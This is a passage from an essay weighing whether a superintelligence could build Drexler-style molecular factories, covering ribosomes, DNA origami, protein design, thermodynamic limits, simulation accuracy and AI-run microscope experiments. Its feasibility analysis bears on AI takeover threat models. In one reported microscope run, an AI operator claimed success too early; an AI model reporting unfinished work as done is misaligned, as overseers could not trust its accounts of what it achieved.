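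At 2 errors per 1,000 amino acids, nearly half of all average-length proteins contain at least one error. *Aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases*, which uses a lower error rate, puts the share at 15 per cent. Cells copy DNA far more accurately, with about one error in 100 million letters. Errors in DNA also matter more, because every later copy inherits them.

The ribosome's own proteins contain about 7,400 amino acids in *E. coli*. If these proteins are made no more accurately than the cell's others, the average ribosome has about 15 wrong amino acids and still works. The growth figures for Drexler's minimal assembler, by contrast, are calculated on the assumption that one misplaced atom ruins a copy.

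### What this proves about assemblers

The ribosome shows that a molecular machine can follow stored instructions to build any of a vast number of products, including parts for another ribosome. Linking 20 amino acids a second, one ribosome could make all the protein in a second ribosome in about six minutes.

A ribosome depends on other molecular machines to make its RNA, attach amino acids to the transfer RNAs that carry them, supply fuel and copy the DNA. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute cut a bacterium's genome down to 473 genes, close to the fewest that would keep it growing in a rich broth. They did not know what 149 of those genes did.

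Ribosomes are much weaker evidence that molecular machines could build arbitrary solids. A ribosome controls only the order of amino acids in a chain and doesn't place atoms at chosen points in space. The chain then folds into its shape, which requires water because folding depends largely on oily amino acids clustering together where water can't reach them. Ribosomes and the proteins they make would not work in a dry factory.

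### Programmable machines made by chemists

Chemists have made far simpler builders from scratch. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester threaded a ring-shaped molecule onto a rod that carried three amino acids in a fixed order. The ring can't get past an amino acid without removing it, so it picks up each one in turn and adds it to a short chain that it carries. About 10¹⁸ of these machines worked in parallel and made milligrams of a product with a single sequence.

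Leigh's machine took about 12 hours to add each amino acid, which made it nearly a million times slower than a ribosome. It also removes the amino acids from its track as it goes, so it can make only one molecule, whereas a ribosome can read the same messenger RNA many times. A chemist who wants a different sequence has to synthesise a new track by ordinary methods.

In 2017 the same group reported a machine of about 150 atoms that holds a molecule on a movable arm. Changing the conditions in the flask swings the arm between two sites, where different versions of a reaction take place. The chemist's choice of positions determines which of four products forms in excess. All four contain the same atoms, joined in the same order but arranged differently in space. In their paper, the group accepted Smalley's view that machines are unlikely ever to manipulate single atoms with this kind of precision,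 and proposed positioning less reactive molecules as the realistic alternative. CBN's experiments have since weakened the case against manipulating single atoms, but everything that works in solution still positions less reactive molecules.

### Structures folded from DNA

DNA can form much larger structures, and they are easy to design. In 2006 Paul Rothemund at Caltech folded a virus's DNA strand, about 7,000 letters long, into flat shapes about 100 nanometres across. The technique, called DNA origami, uses some 200 short strands as staples. Each staple binds to separate stretches of the long strand and pulls them together, and the shape forms by itself as a warm solution of the strands cools. Since every staple has a known place, a researcher can attach other molecules at chosen points about 6 nanometres apart.

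Software now does most of the design work. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) describes a program that turns a solid shape into a mesh, finds a route for the long strand through it and writes out the staple sequences. Researchers have made DNA boxes that release a drug when the right molecule unlocks them, and frames that hold proteins or metal particles. Dam lists poor stability, the difficulty of large-scale manufacture and possible immune reactions among the remaining obstacles to practical use.

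DNA machines can also move under outside control. In 2018 Friedrich Simmel's group in Munich mounted a 25-nanometre DNA arm on a DNA plate and used an electric field to swing it within milliseconds. But DNA is too soft to position atoms. An arm of that length made of six parallel double helices, a common way to stiffen DNA, has a stiffness of about 0.0016 newtons per metre when fixed at one end. Heat moves its tip by about 1.6 nanometres, ten times the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond.

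### Proteins designed from scratch

Proteins can hold atoms in place much more precisely, and they are getting easier to design. In 2003, David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature. Progress became much faster after 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most natural proteins from their sequences.

RFdiffusion, which Baker's group published in 2023, designs new protein backbones. It starts with a random cloud of amino-acid positions and adjusts it step by step until it looks like the backbone of a real protein. A second program proposes an amino-acid sequence for that backbone, and AlphaFold or a similar program predicts whether the sequence would fold as intended. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold.

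In 2025 Baker's group reported designed enzymes that split molecules called esters. Their crystal structures matched the designs to within a tenth of a nanometre. The best enzyme was about as efficient as a typical natural one, though the group tested it on an ester that splits easily.

In 2022 the group also reported designed machine parts, protein axles that sit inside protein rings. They resemble Drexler's diamondoid sleeve bearing, which has not been built, but are made of softer material. Electron microscope images showed the rings at several different angles on their axles, which suggests that they can turn. Nothing drives them yet, so they turn back and forth at random.

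### The missing step between soft and stiff

In Drexler's plan, molecules like these would form the first and crudest of a series of builders, each stiffer than the last. This first builder could have a DNA frame and tools made of designed proteins. It could still work despite the frame's wobble, because a protein can wrap around the molecules it holds, as enzymes do. A block that fits its neighbours in only one position could settle there even if the arm brings it in a nanometre or two off target.

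Researchers have demonstrated some of the pieces separately. In 2016 Frances Arnold's group at Caltech altered a bacterial protein so that it bonds carbon to silicon, which no living thing is known to do. In 2018 Chunhai Fan and colleagues coated DNA origami with silica, which copied the overall shape of the DNA into a harder material and made the structures up to ten times tougher. But the coating is a glass, so its atoms are not in chosen places, and the coated structures did not build anything.

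Nobody has shown a programmable soft machine that bonds blocks into a stiff part of chosen design, then uses that part to build something the machine could not have built alone. Drexler's whole series of machine generations depends on this step. Better protein design makes the step easier to attempt, but even 20 more years of better enzymes would not demonstrate it.

CBN's approach avoids the problem by starting with a hard crystal and a large instrument, but CBN must then replace the instrument with machinery small enough to copy.

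### Whether life is already close to the limit

Moving from soft biological machines to stiff ones is worthwhile only if the stiff machines are much better than cells. Yudkowsky is confident that they would be, and has said that they could greatly exceed biology in strength and energy density. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) argues instead that cells already work at the limits of thermodynamic efficiency, so even a superintelligence could not make self-copying machines that were significantly more efficient.

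The table compares measurements of living things with the figures for diamond-like machines, nearly all of which are calculations.

| Quantity | Living things | Diamond-like machines |
|---|---|---|
| Tensile strength | About 1 billion pascals (spider silk) | Above 50 billion pascals |
| Motor power per cubic centimetre | About 40 watts (the motor in ATP synthase) | 1 billion watts |
| Assembly steps per second | About 20 (ribosome) | 1 million |
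| Time for a builder to assemble its own mass | About 19 minutes (ribosome) | 4 seconds |
| Heat released per kilogram of product | 5 MJ (*E. coli*) | 0.1 to 100 MJ |
| Time to copy itself | 20 minutes (*E. coli* in rich broth) | 100 seconds (assembler) to an hour (factory) |

### Strength and power

Yudkowsky often says that weak forces hold proteins together instead of strong covalent bonds, and he has spoken of "covalently bonded equivalents of biology". A physicist who simulates crystals professionally objected that this is bad chemistry. Covalent bonds run the whole length of every protein chain, and some also link different parts of a folded chain, so a bacterium is already "covalently bonded".

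Yudkowsky's answer appears in *why yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*. He accepts that proteins contain strong bonds but argues that a structure fails at its weakest links. Steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. He compares a folded protein to "spaghetti held together by static cling".

The physicist is right about the wording, and Yudkowsky is right that weak links matter. But an organic chemist who joined the argument pointed out that many weak bonds can add up to a strong one. In collagen or Kevlar, a chain past a certain length has so many weak bonds to its neighbours that it snaps before it slides out. Yudkowsky puts the forces that fold proteins at a hundredth of the strength of covalent bonds, but the difference between the best materials is smaller. Drexler's figure for the strength of diamond-like parts is about 50 times that of spider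 silk, and less than 20 times for the same weight.

Toughness, or resistance to cracking, is also a separate property from strength. A commenter in the same discussion looked up the usual measure of toughness and found values of 2 to 4 for bone, about 2 for ordinary diamond and as much as 26.6 for an engineered diamond with a finer internal structure. Another commenter, a physicist, expected the best carbon composite to beat bone, tooth and silk by less than a factor of ten.

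Brittleness matters less in very small parts, because cracks usually start at flaws and a small enough part may have none. In 2018 Amit Banerjee and colleagues bent diamond needles a few hundred nanometres wide, stretching them by up to 9 per cent at a stress of roughly 90 billion pascals, and the needles sprang back. Drexler's strength figure is therefore believable for small flawless parts, though a large diamond beam could still shatter.

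The claim about energy density covers both fuel storage and mechanical power. Biology already stores fuel very well, since fat holds about 38 MJ per kilogram, not far below petrol. Its mechanical power may have enormous room for improvement. The protein motor in ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, can turn about 130 times a second, producing about 40 watts per cubic centimetre. Even if cooling limited Drexler's diamond-like motor to 100,000 watts per cubic centimetre, it would still produce 2,500 times as much power as the protein motor for the same volume. Nobody has built Drexler's motor, though, so this part of Yudkowsky's case rests on calculation.

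### Energy per operation

Cannell writes that cells "copy DNA using near minimal energy". Kempes and colleagues provide a way to test this. They used a generalised version of Landauer's limit to calculate the least energy any process would need to pick the right building blocks out of a random mixture. The minimum for picking one amino acid out of 20 is kT × ln 20, and the ribosome uses about 26 times as much. The minimum for picking one DNA letter out of four is kT × ln 4, and the cell uses about 165 times as much.

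The minimum energy depends on how one counts the disorder in the mixture. Counting every building block as distinct, even from others of the same type, lowers both ratios to about 16. Kempes and colleagues also leave out part of the energy needed to pull molecules from a three-dimensional solution into a line. Including it would raise the minimum, bringing it closer to what the real processes use.

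Cells use about 12 times the minimum energy to copy DNA and make proteins, even when that minimum is raised to account for reliability. Cannell's defenders can argue for raising it because Landauer's limit is too low for an operation that has to be reliable. Keeping errors down to a fraction ε takes an energy difference of about kT × ln(1/ε), which is about 18 kT for DNA copied with one error in 100 million letters and about 6 kT for proteins with 2 errors per 1,000. The comparison assumes that the cell must give up all of this energy as heat, which is generous to Cannell because a slow process could recover some of it.

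So "near minimal" is an exaggeration, but the waste is modest by engineering standards. A ribosome that worked at the theoretical minimum would reduce the ATP use of *E. coli* by only about half. People on Cannell's side have also cited England's estimate that *E. coli* gives off only a few times the least possible heat, but Kolchinsky's criticism removes most of the support for that estimate.

*Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?* quotes Cannell's larger claim that cells are "pareto-optimal practical nanobots". A design is Pareto-optimal if no change can improve it in one respect without making it worse in another. The ribosome gives this claim some support, since mutations that speed it up can also make it less accurate. Green plants give it less support, since they turn at most about 5 or 6 per cent of the energy in sunlight into living matter, while ordinary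 solar panels turn more than 20 per cent into electricity. A machine would lose some of that energy when turning the electricity into fuel or materials, but plants still leave room for improvement.

Even if cells are Pareto-optimal, that would not rule out machines that are far better at particular tasks. A commenter on Cannell's essay noted that birds may fly further on a calorie than jet aircraft, but a jet carries hundreds of people and flies much faster. Cannell's argument counts against a machine that has to outdo cells at everything while using less energy, but not against one with a large power supply and a single job.

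Yudkowsky also argues, with examples, that evolution misses good designs. If a strong blow tears muscle before it breaks bone, stronger bone brings no advantage. A freely rotating wheel is useless without a bearing, and he knows of only three cases in which evolution produced one, including ATP synthase and the tail of swimming bacteria. These examples are good reasons to think that better designs exist, but they don't show that any particular one can be built.

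### Speed, copying and damage

In theory, stiff machines are clearly faster than biological ones, but their advantage in copying time is smaller. Drexler's factory would need an hour to copy itself, and the factories in Yudkowsky and Soares's book also double every hour. *E. coli* takes 20 minutes, and the fastest known bacterium takes less than ten. These bacterial times are for growth in rich broth, which favors the bacteria in this comparison. Only the calculated time for small assemblers, about 100 seconds, is clearly shorter.

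Soft parts can also work quickly and repeatedly, an advantage that bond strengths don't measure. An enzyme grips a molecule weakly, changes it and lets it go, and some enzymes do this a million times a second. Most enzymes are then ready for the next molecule, whereas a tool like CBN's would need recharging after every transfer.

Cells recover well from damage. Many proteins fold back into shape after mild heating, and enzymes can cut a broken protein into amino acids that ribosomes can reuse. A broken diamond part is harder to repair or recycle. A factory could burn its diamond scrap and build new parts from the carbon dioxide, but a microscopic free-living machine could not keep a hot furnace next to its working parts, because heat spreads too quickly over such short distances.

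Kempes and colleagues calculate that the smallest bacteria devote most of their protein-making to replacing damaged proteins. These bacteria use more than ten times as much energy per useful link as the largest bacteria do. Diamond-like parts should need replacing much less often, and they could work at temperatures that would destroy any cell. No known organism grows above about 122 °C.

Some critics go further and argue that microscopic machines better than cells are practically impossible. In their view, parts without liquid around them would stick together, and pumps could not keep a vacuum inside something that constantly takes in material. They argue that a machine would also need flexible enzymes to make its own fuel and building blocks, and ribosomes to make those enzymes. They conclude that such a machine would already be a cell, and that a robot arm inside it would be useless.

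CBN's results are evidence against one of this argument's assumptions, that controlled chemistry always needs something like an enzyme. The rest of the argument is strongest against a free-living machine that has to feed itself, an idea Drexler gave up in favour of factories. A factory can rely on outside equipment. It could also use bacteria to grow the bulk materials and stiff machines to make only the parts that bacteria can't.

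## How far intelligence can replace experiment

No one has yet built a soft molecular machine that makes a stiff one, or a small arm that repeats CBN's reactions without a laboratory around it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to solve such problems mostly by thinking, with a fairly short stage of tests. People who run experiments tend to think that laboratory work would limit the speed of progress, however clever the designer. The two sides disagree about how much of a new device's behaviour a designer can work out from existing knowledge, and about how many rounds of experiment the rest would take.

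### The case for thought

Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 story "That Alien Message" that people extract much less from their data than it contains. In the story, a civilisation of unusually intelligent people receives a short series of images from another universe. They have years to study each image because the senders think far more slowly than they do. They work out the physics of the senders' universe and gain control of molecular machinery there before the senders realise what is happening. Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame.

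Yudkowsky did not say that the third frame would confirm the hypothesis. Einstein's and Newton's predictions for an apple falling near the Earth's surface differ by about one part in a billion, which is too little for any webcam to show. Molecular engineering is easier in this respect because physicists already have the right theory. Quantum mechanics governs how atoms bond, and hardly anyone expects ordinary chemistry to reveal an exception. A designer still has to compute what the known laws imply for a particular arrangement of atoms and observe what state the actual tools and materials are in.

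Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering, the study of machines that known physics allows but nobody can yet build. Because it starts from known physics, his argument doesn't need a mind that can reconstruct physics from a few pictures. The designer uses parts that are easy to analyse and leaves wide margins for error, for example by planning for a slower machine in case drag is higher than expected.

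Margins of this kind protect against a wrong number, but not against an effect that nobody thought to include. Tsiolkovsky's 1903 equation for how much fuel a rocket needs is still correct. But in the 1960s, engineers needed about 2,000 full-scale tests to cure a combustion instability in the F-1, the engine that powered the first stage of the American Moon rocket. They knew the laws of combustion but couldn't calculate from them how the fuel would burn inside that engine.

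Drexler has more recently argued in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that AI tools for molecular design remove an obstacle that long held up the first stage of his plan. The success of designed proteins gives him some support. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over half a century, so it replaced new experiments partly with the results of old ones. Nobody has comparable data on diamondoid parts or mechanosynthetic reactions, so anyone designing them would have to make up for the missing data with calculation.

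### The case for experiment

In 2023 a computational physicist looking into what had become of diamond mechanosynthesis asked Philip Moriarty about the experiments at Nottingham. Moriarty said his group gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the relevant diamond surface atom by atom, and an experimenter who can't see the surface can't tell whether a carbon atom has landed on it. The Nottingham group moved to silicon, where it used the microscope tip to flip atoms back and forth like a mechanical switch. The calculations of which tool would best place carbon on diamond went untested.

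The physicist saw this as a practical obstacle that a theorist easily misses. The point is weaker against a superintelligence, because a system that had read the whole microscopy literature would have known that diamond was hard to image. It might have started with silicon, as CBN did. It would have had more trouble with things nobody had written down, such as the condition of a particular tip on a particular day.

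The physicist's other arguments apply more widely. High-quality quantum calculations can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer, and they are still approximate. People also have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed. An automated laboratory could take over much of this work, but somebody would first have to build it without help from nanotechnology. As one reader objected, the analysis does not directly answer Yudkowsky, because the physicist was considering roughly the next decade and assumed that AI would not rapidly improve itself.

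Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the case more generally in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He asked how much extra progress an extra unit of intelligence brings, and listed five factors that limit it. The examples in the last column apply his list to molecular manufacturing.

| Factor | What Amodei means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells, machines and people work at their own pace, and some experiments have to wait for others | Growing a culture of bacteria, or cooling a microscope |
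| Need for data | Cleverness can't make up for missing facts | Which of two almost equally strong bonds breaks first |
| Intrinsic complexity | Some systems are chaotic or too complicated to predict far ahead | What a voltage pulse does to the end of a tip |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and the need for cooperation slow things down | A DNA supplier that checks its customers' orders |
| Physical laws | Some limits hold for any mind | The least heat that erasing a bit can release |

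Amodei thinks an intelligent system could, in time, get round most of these limits, for example by inventing a test in a dish that gives the same answer as a slower test in an animal. He guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, but he rejected the idea of a transformation within days. The physicist guessed that Drexler's nanofactories would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Amodei's factor of ten would cut that minimum to six years if it applied to nanofactories too.

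### What a computer can work out

In principle, the Schrödinger equation determines how any group of atoms behaves, but solving it exactly is practical only for very small groups. Electrons repel one another, so what one electron does depends on where all the others are. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, describing one electron takes a thousand numbers, while describing the ten electrons of a water molecule takes 10³⁰, because every combination of positions needs its own number.

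Chemists use a more compact description, in which electrons occupy a limited set of regions called orbitals. An exact calculation still has to include every way of filling them. Ten electrons, half of each spin, can fill 20 orbitals in about 240 million ways, which a computer can handle. For 20 electrons and 40 orbitals, the number is about 7 × 10¹⁷, or three billion times as many. Even with a million times more computing power, a superintelligence using this method could not double the size of the molecule it calculates.

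It would not have to rely on this method, because good approximations exist. The most widely used is density functional theory, which replaces the full description of the electrons with their density, meaning how much electron there is at each point in three-dimensional space. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density alone determines the lowest energy of the system. Their proof does not supply the formula for calculating that energy from the density. Chemists have to approximate one part of the formula, the exchange-correlation term, which covers how electrons avoid one another.

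The table compares the main methods. The errors are rough, because they vary a great deal with the kind of molecule.

| Method | Extra cost of doubling the number of atoms | Typical error in a reaction energy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution for a given set of orbitals | Millions or billions of times | Only what the choice of orbitals causes |
| Coupled cluster, the usual standard for accuracy | About 128 times | 0.04 eV |
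| Density functional theory | About 8 times | 0.1 to 0.3 eV |
| Machine-learned force model | About twice | The error in its training data, plus its own |

The rate of a reaction depends exponentially on its energy barrier. An error of 0.1 eV in the barrier, which is only 2% of the energy of a 5 eV bond, changes the predicted rate about 50-fold at room temperature.

A machine-learned force model is a neural network trained on many density functional calculations to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. In May 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million such calculations on groups of up to 350 atoms. It took about 6 billion processor hours to produce. Models trained on it can run about 10,000 times faster than density functional calculations.

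On Matbench Discovery, a standard test on crystals, the best models of 2025 differed from density functional theory by about 0.02 eV per atom. Much of this error cancels in comparisons between two arrangements of the same atoms, but the error can be larger for unusual arrangements. In 2025 Bowen Deng and colleagues reported that three widely used models systematically underestimated energies and forces for surfaces, defects and atoms crossing energy barriers, because most of their training examples were crystals near equilibrium. Mechanosynthesis consists almost entirely of such cases. Deng's group corrected much of the problem with a little extra training data, so it seems to be a fault in those models rather than a limit of the method.

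A model trained on density functional theory also reproduces the theory's errors, and AI is beginning to reduce those. In June 2025 Microsoft researchers described Skala, a version of the theory's exchange-correlation term learned by a neural network from very accurate calculations on small molecules. On a standard test of the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms, its average error was about 0.05 eV, close to what chemists want for predicting reactions. The test doesn't include silicon surfaces with dangling bonds.

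Simulations also cover very short times. Each step usually moves the atoms forward by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so one microsecond cycle of Drexler's arm would require a billion steps. At a hundred steps a second, that would take nearly four months. The designer can save most of that time by simulating only the moments when bonds form or break. But a failure that happens once in 10¹⁵ cycles will practically never turn up by chance in a simulation, so someone has to think of it first and then calculate how likely it is.

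### Energies too close to call

The errors matter less for some reactions than for others. When Barrera and colleagues removed hydrogen from silicon, the transfer released about 2 eV, and in their calculation the barrier vanished as the tool and the silicon came together. An error of 0.2 eV would not have changed the direction of the reaction. Someone could have predicted with confidence, without any experiment, that the hydrogen would move, but not that the tool would take the wrong atom in seven of the 27 removals.

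Placing carbon on silicon is much harder to predict. CBN's calculated strengths for the two competing bonds differ by only 0.06 eV, and the bond with the slightly higher calculated strength broke. The difference is smaller than the usual error of density functional theory, so these calculations can't determine which bond is stronger.

Bond energies alone don't determine which of the two bonds breaks. A bond breaks when the force on it exceeds what it can bear, which depends on how steeply its energy rises as it stretches, the angle of the pull and how far the surrounding atoms move. Cowie and colleagues point out that the retreating tool also strains the bonds between the silicon atoms underneath. Their simulation of the whole movement, which gave the right result, used density functional theory for the reacting atoms and a less computationally demanding approximation for the rest.

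This is a success for calculation, but on only one reaction. The simulation started from only one of several ways the tool's legs can attach to the surface. It gives a mechanism but not a yield, so it doesn't explain why the step fails 7 per cent of the time. Cowie and colleagues don't yet know which of several possible causes produces one of the most common failures, in which the tool takes a neighbouring hydrogen atom.

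Earlier work on diamond shows how much can depend on the details of a simulation. In 2004 Freitas, Merkle and two co-authors simulated a tool for depositing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. Leaving the pair on the surface took about 1 eV more than pulling it away again. A germanium version of the tool deposited the pair in one of five simulated attempts, and a silicon version never did. Two years later, in a more elaborate simulation by an overlapping team, the germanium tool succeeded every time. No experiment has shown which result was right.

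A good designer would look for reactions in which the energies are far apart. The CBN team did this with its silicon-removing tool, which holds its head almost 0.3 eV more tightly than the original tool does and worked in every attempt. With a wide margin, calculation can replace many tests, but the designer has to give up every reaction that lacks one. Smalley's question about the "short list" was how many reactions would be left. Fast force models could screen far more candidates than either he or Drexler could have checked in 2003, so experimenters would need to test only the promising ones.

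### AI at the microscope

AI can still speed up experiments that are unavoidable. In *Efficient and Safe Molecular Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Constraint Solving*, Pranger, Ramsauer and colleagues describe how an operator uses an STM to build a structure out of molecules. The operator must find out how a particular molecule responds to the tip, plan when and where to move each one, and make hundreds of movements by hand. The whole process can take experts months.

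*Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee automated much of the work with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score. Carbon monoxide molecules were scattered on a copper surface at about 10 kelvin. A neural network found them in the STM image, and an ordinary algorithm matched each molecule to a target. The learning program then chose the voltage, current and speed for dragging the molecule with the tip. The score rose as the molecule approached the target and jumped to 100 when it arrived. Because every real move needs a new image afterwards, the team first trained the program on a stored set of moves with mostly random settings.

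The largest structure had 37 molecules, arranged so that electrons on the copper behaved like those in graphene. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), which carries the US Department of Energy's announcement of the journal version, reports that building it took about 900 attempted moves over 25 hours. That is about 40 minutes per molecule, slightly slower than Eigler and Schweizer were when they positioned xenon atoms by hand in 1989.

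The announcement first says that the system worked for more than 25 hours without a human operator, but later calls it semi-automated. Narasimha and colleagues report that the tip sometimes changed and the molecules began to move the wrong way, so a person had to recondition the tip before the program could continue. They also had to retrain the program when they fitted a new tip. The system mainly saved the operator's time. A convenient surface increased speed more than a learning algorithm did. The program that Kalff's group used in 2016 involved no learning, yet it wrote a bit in about ten seconds because the gaps in the chlorine layer could sit only at fixed sites.

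In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) used AI to recondition the tip of a microscope at Boston College. They connected large language models to a low-temperature STM with a tungsten tip and a crystal of iron and tellurium. An expert first taught the system how to reshape the tip by pressing it repeatedly into the surface or applying voltage pulses, and how to tell a bad tip from a dirty sample. For the first unassisted run, the team deliberately spoiled the tip and left OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to repair it. After 70.8 minutes, the model had an image that clearly showed the atomic lattice. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did the same with a different tip in 116 minutes, even though the motor that moves the tip to new areas had jammed. Its instructions mentioned the jam. A smaller model failed with identical instructions.

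Experts can spend hours on this task, so these are good results, although there were only two such runs. In the second run, Claude twice applied a 5-volt pulse lasting a thousandth of a second. The first pulse left the tip with several competing points, and the second sharpened it. No instrument showed how the atoms at the end of the tip were arranged, so even a much more intelligent operator would probably have had to try a pulse and look at the result.

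Other runs went wrong for reasons less related to atoms. In one, the researchers deliberately bent a tip and loaded it without telling the AI. The AI claimed success too early, then noticed that the current jumped where the surface was smooth and suggested that the tip had a second point. It never worked out that the tip was bent. The person who took over couldn't restore full resolution either. The bend is obvious in an ordinary optical microscope, but Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the available measurements were enough to identify the fault.

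With a fresh, straight tip, the AI searched for 222 minutes, found dirt everywhere it could reach and stopped. A person then turned the sample holder by 120 degrees, which software could not do, and the AI finished in 29 minutes. When the motor first jammed, nobody told the AI, and it guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto the glue. A person eventually explained the problem and raised the motor's voltage, which the researchers had not let the AI change, for safety reasons. Even then, 6,000 commanded steps moved the tip by only about 6.5 nanometres.

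A better reasoner might have diagnosed the jam but could not have turned the holder. A camera would have shown the bent tip and a small motor could have rotated the sample, so a laboratory built for AI operators would avoid both problems.

AI can also interpret results faster. In *Physics-Grounded Simulation Enables Zero-Shot Molecular and Reaction Analysis in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on simulated images to recognise the products of a reaction on copper, without showing it any real images of that reaction. On ten real test images, it scored up to 0.92 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly identified molecules. The simulation drew atoms as plain spheres, and the method reached a score of about 0.85 within an hour. The team estimated that generating the images with density functional theory would have taken more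 than 200 hours.

The network did well only because another program had used chemical knowledge to narrow the likely products down to 15. When the team gave the network all of the more than 5,000 conceivable products, it recognised nothing. Prior knowledge replaced the slow work of labelling images by hand, but researchers still had to heat the sample and take the images.

### Rounds and calendar time

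Suppose that developing a technology takes R rounds of experiment, each of which depends on the result of the one before, and that a round takes time t on average. The calendar time is then

T = R × t

| Successive rounds | One hour each | One day each | One week each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hours | 10 days | 10 weeks |
| 100 | 4 days | 3 months | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 2.7 years | 19 years |

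Intelligence mainly reduces R, because a better designer makes fewer mistakes and learns more from each result. It reduces t less, because faster thinking doesn't speed up the physical work in each round.

Parallel laboratories reduce R when experiments don't depend on one another. Suppose each design for a part has a 5 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. A laboratory that tests one design per round needs 20 rounds on average. A hundred laboratories testing different designs have a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one that works in the first round. But if the plan consists of 100 machines, each of which has to build the next, it takes at least 100 rounds, however many laboratories there are.

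The designer could skip the tests between some of these steps. But if each new machine has a 90 per cent chance of working at the first attempt, the chance that ten untested machines in a row all work is only about 35 per cent. Skipping tests also saves only the time spent on measurement, because each machine must still be built before it can build the next.

Better instruments reduce t, so molecular manufacturing might speed itself up. If the first round took a week and every new machine halved the length of the next round, the whole series would take less than two weeks, however many rounds it had. Drexler's arms, with cycles of a microsecond, would make very fast experimental equipment. But the first rounds have to use ordinary equipment until some machine is good enough to improve the experiments themselves. These early rounds would probably take most of the calendar time.

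No one knows how large R is. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario allows about a week. He noted that some laboratories at the time promised to deliver custom DNA or proteins within 72 hours, which leaves time for two deliveries, so almost everything would have to work the first time. Daily rounds for a year would allow 365, which would be much easier for the designer and still extremely fast by industry standards. By comparison, CBN has published four reactions in the nine years since the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it, although it also had to develop a new kind of microscope.

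### The record of forecasts

People have been predicting dates for molecular manufacturing for 40 years, and most of the dates have been too early. Some readers took *Engines of Creation* (1986) to promise assemblers by about 2016, although Drexler and his co-authors called the timetable unpredictable in 1991. In 1999 Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, but he has since disowned much of what he wrote at that age. The Nanofactory Collaboration planned to have mechanosynthesis, programmable assembly and mass parallel operation working by 2023, and commercial nanofactories by 2030. Something like mechanosynthesis arrived in 2025 and 2026, on silicon instead of diamond.

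Sceptics have made mistakes too. The physicist who wrote to Moriarty in 2023 called research on diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead" and said that placing a single pair of carbon atoms on a surface had proved too hard. A reader replied that two or three private companies were still working on it. Less than three years later, CBN reported placing carbon pairs on silicon in 184 of 197 attempts.

In 2022, a researcher with a doctorate in a relevant field made more detailed estimates after the equivalent of about nine months' full-time work on the subject. The estimates, which the researcher described as very rough, cover "advanced nanotechnology", a somewhat broader category than Drexler's factories. The researcher put the chance that it is feasible at 20 to 70 per cent and, if it is, the median date for its arrival at 2110. The chance of its arriving by 2040 was 4 to 5 per cent overall. The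 chance of its arriving by then and before AI transformed the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution was only 1 to 2 per cent, so more than half of the chance of arrival by 2040 depended on AI.

The same researcher guessed that the field had come perhaps 10 per cent of the way in 35 years. At that pace the rest would take another 315 years, so finishing even by 2110 would require much faster progress. The researcher also thought scanning probes were probably not the most promising approach, but by 2026 they had produced the clearest demonstrations of mechanosynthesis.

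This history doesn't show what a superintelligence could do, because the research so far has depended on human scientists, most of them with small budgets. But the enthusiasts' predicted dates were wrong largely because the work involved more steps, and harder ones, than they had foreseen. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to need only a few rounds of experiment also has to guess the number and difficulty of steps that nobody has yet tried.

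## What could be built with perfect control of atoms, and without it

Even if someone had taken all those steps, and a factory could put every atom exactly where its designer wanted it, physical law would still limit what the products could do. The strongest possible materials are only about 20 times stronger than the best sold today, but the energy available from the Sun is trillions of times what people use.

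### Ceilings that remain

A solid can't be stronger than its bonds allow. In 2008 researchers at Columbia University pushed a fine diamond point into nearly flawless sheets of graphene and found that the material broke at about 130 billion pascals. That is 65 times the strength of a very strong steel and nearly 20 times that of the best commercial carbon fibre, and no known solid is much stronger. Weight matters too, so engineers often compare the longest cable that could hang without snapping under its own weight:

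L = σ / (ρg)

Here σ is the strength of the material, ρ is its density and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The limit is about 26 kilometres for the steel, 400 for the carbon fibre and 5,800 for flawless graphene. Placing atoms perfectly could give a large object the strength of a tiny flawless sheet, but it couldn't strengthen the bonds between them.

Many designs would not come near this ceiling. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an artificial red blood cell that Freitas designed in 1998. The cell is a diamond or sapphire sphere a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Freitas calculated that it could hold gas at 100,000 atmospheres, but planned to fill it to only 1,000. At that pressure it would still deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. Hydrogen cars already have tanks that hold about 700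 atmospheres, so the main difficulty is making a tank that small, with its own pumps and sensors.

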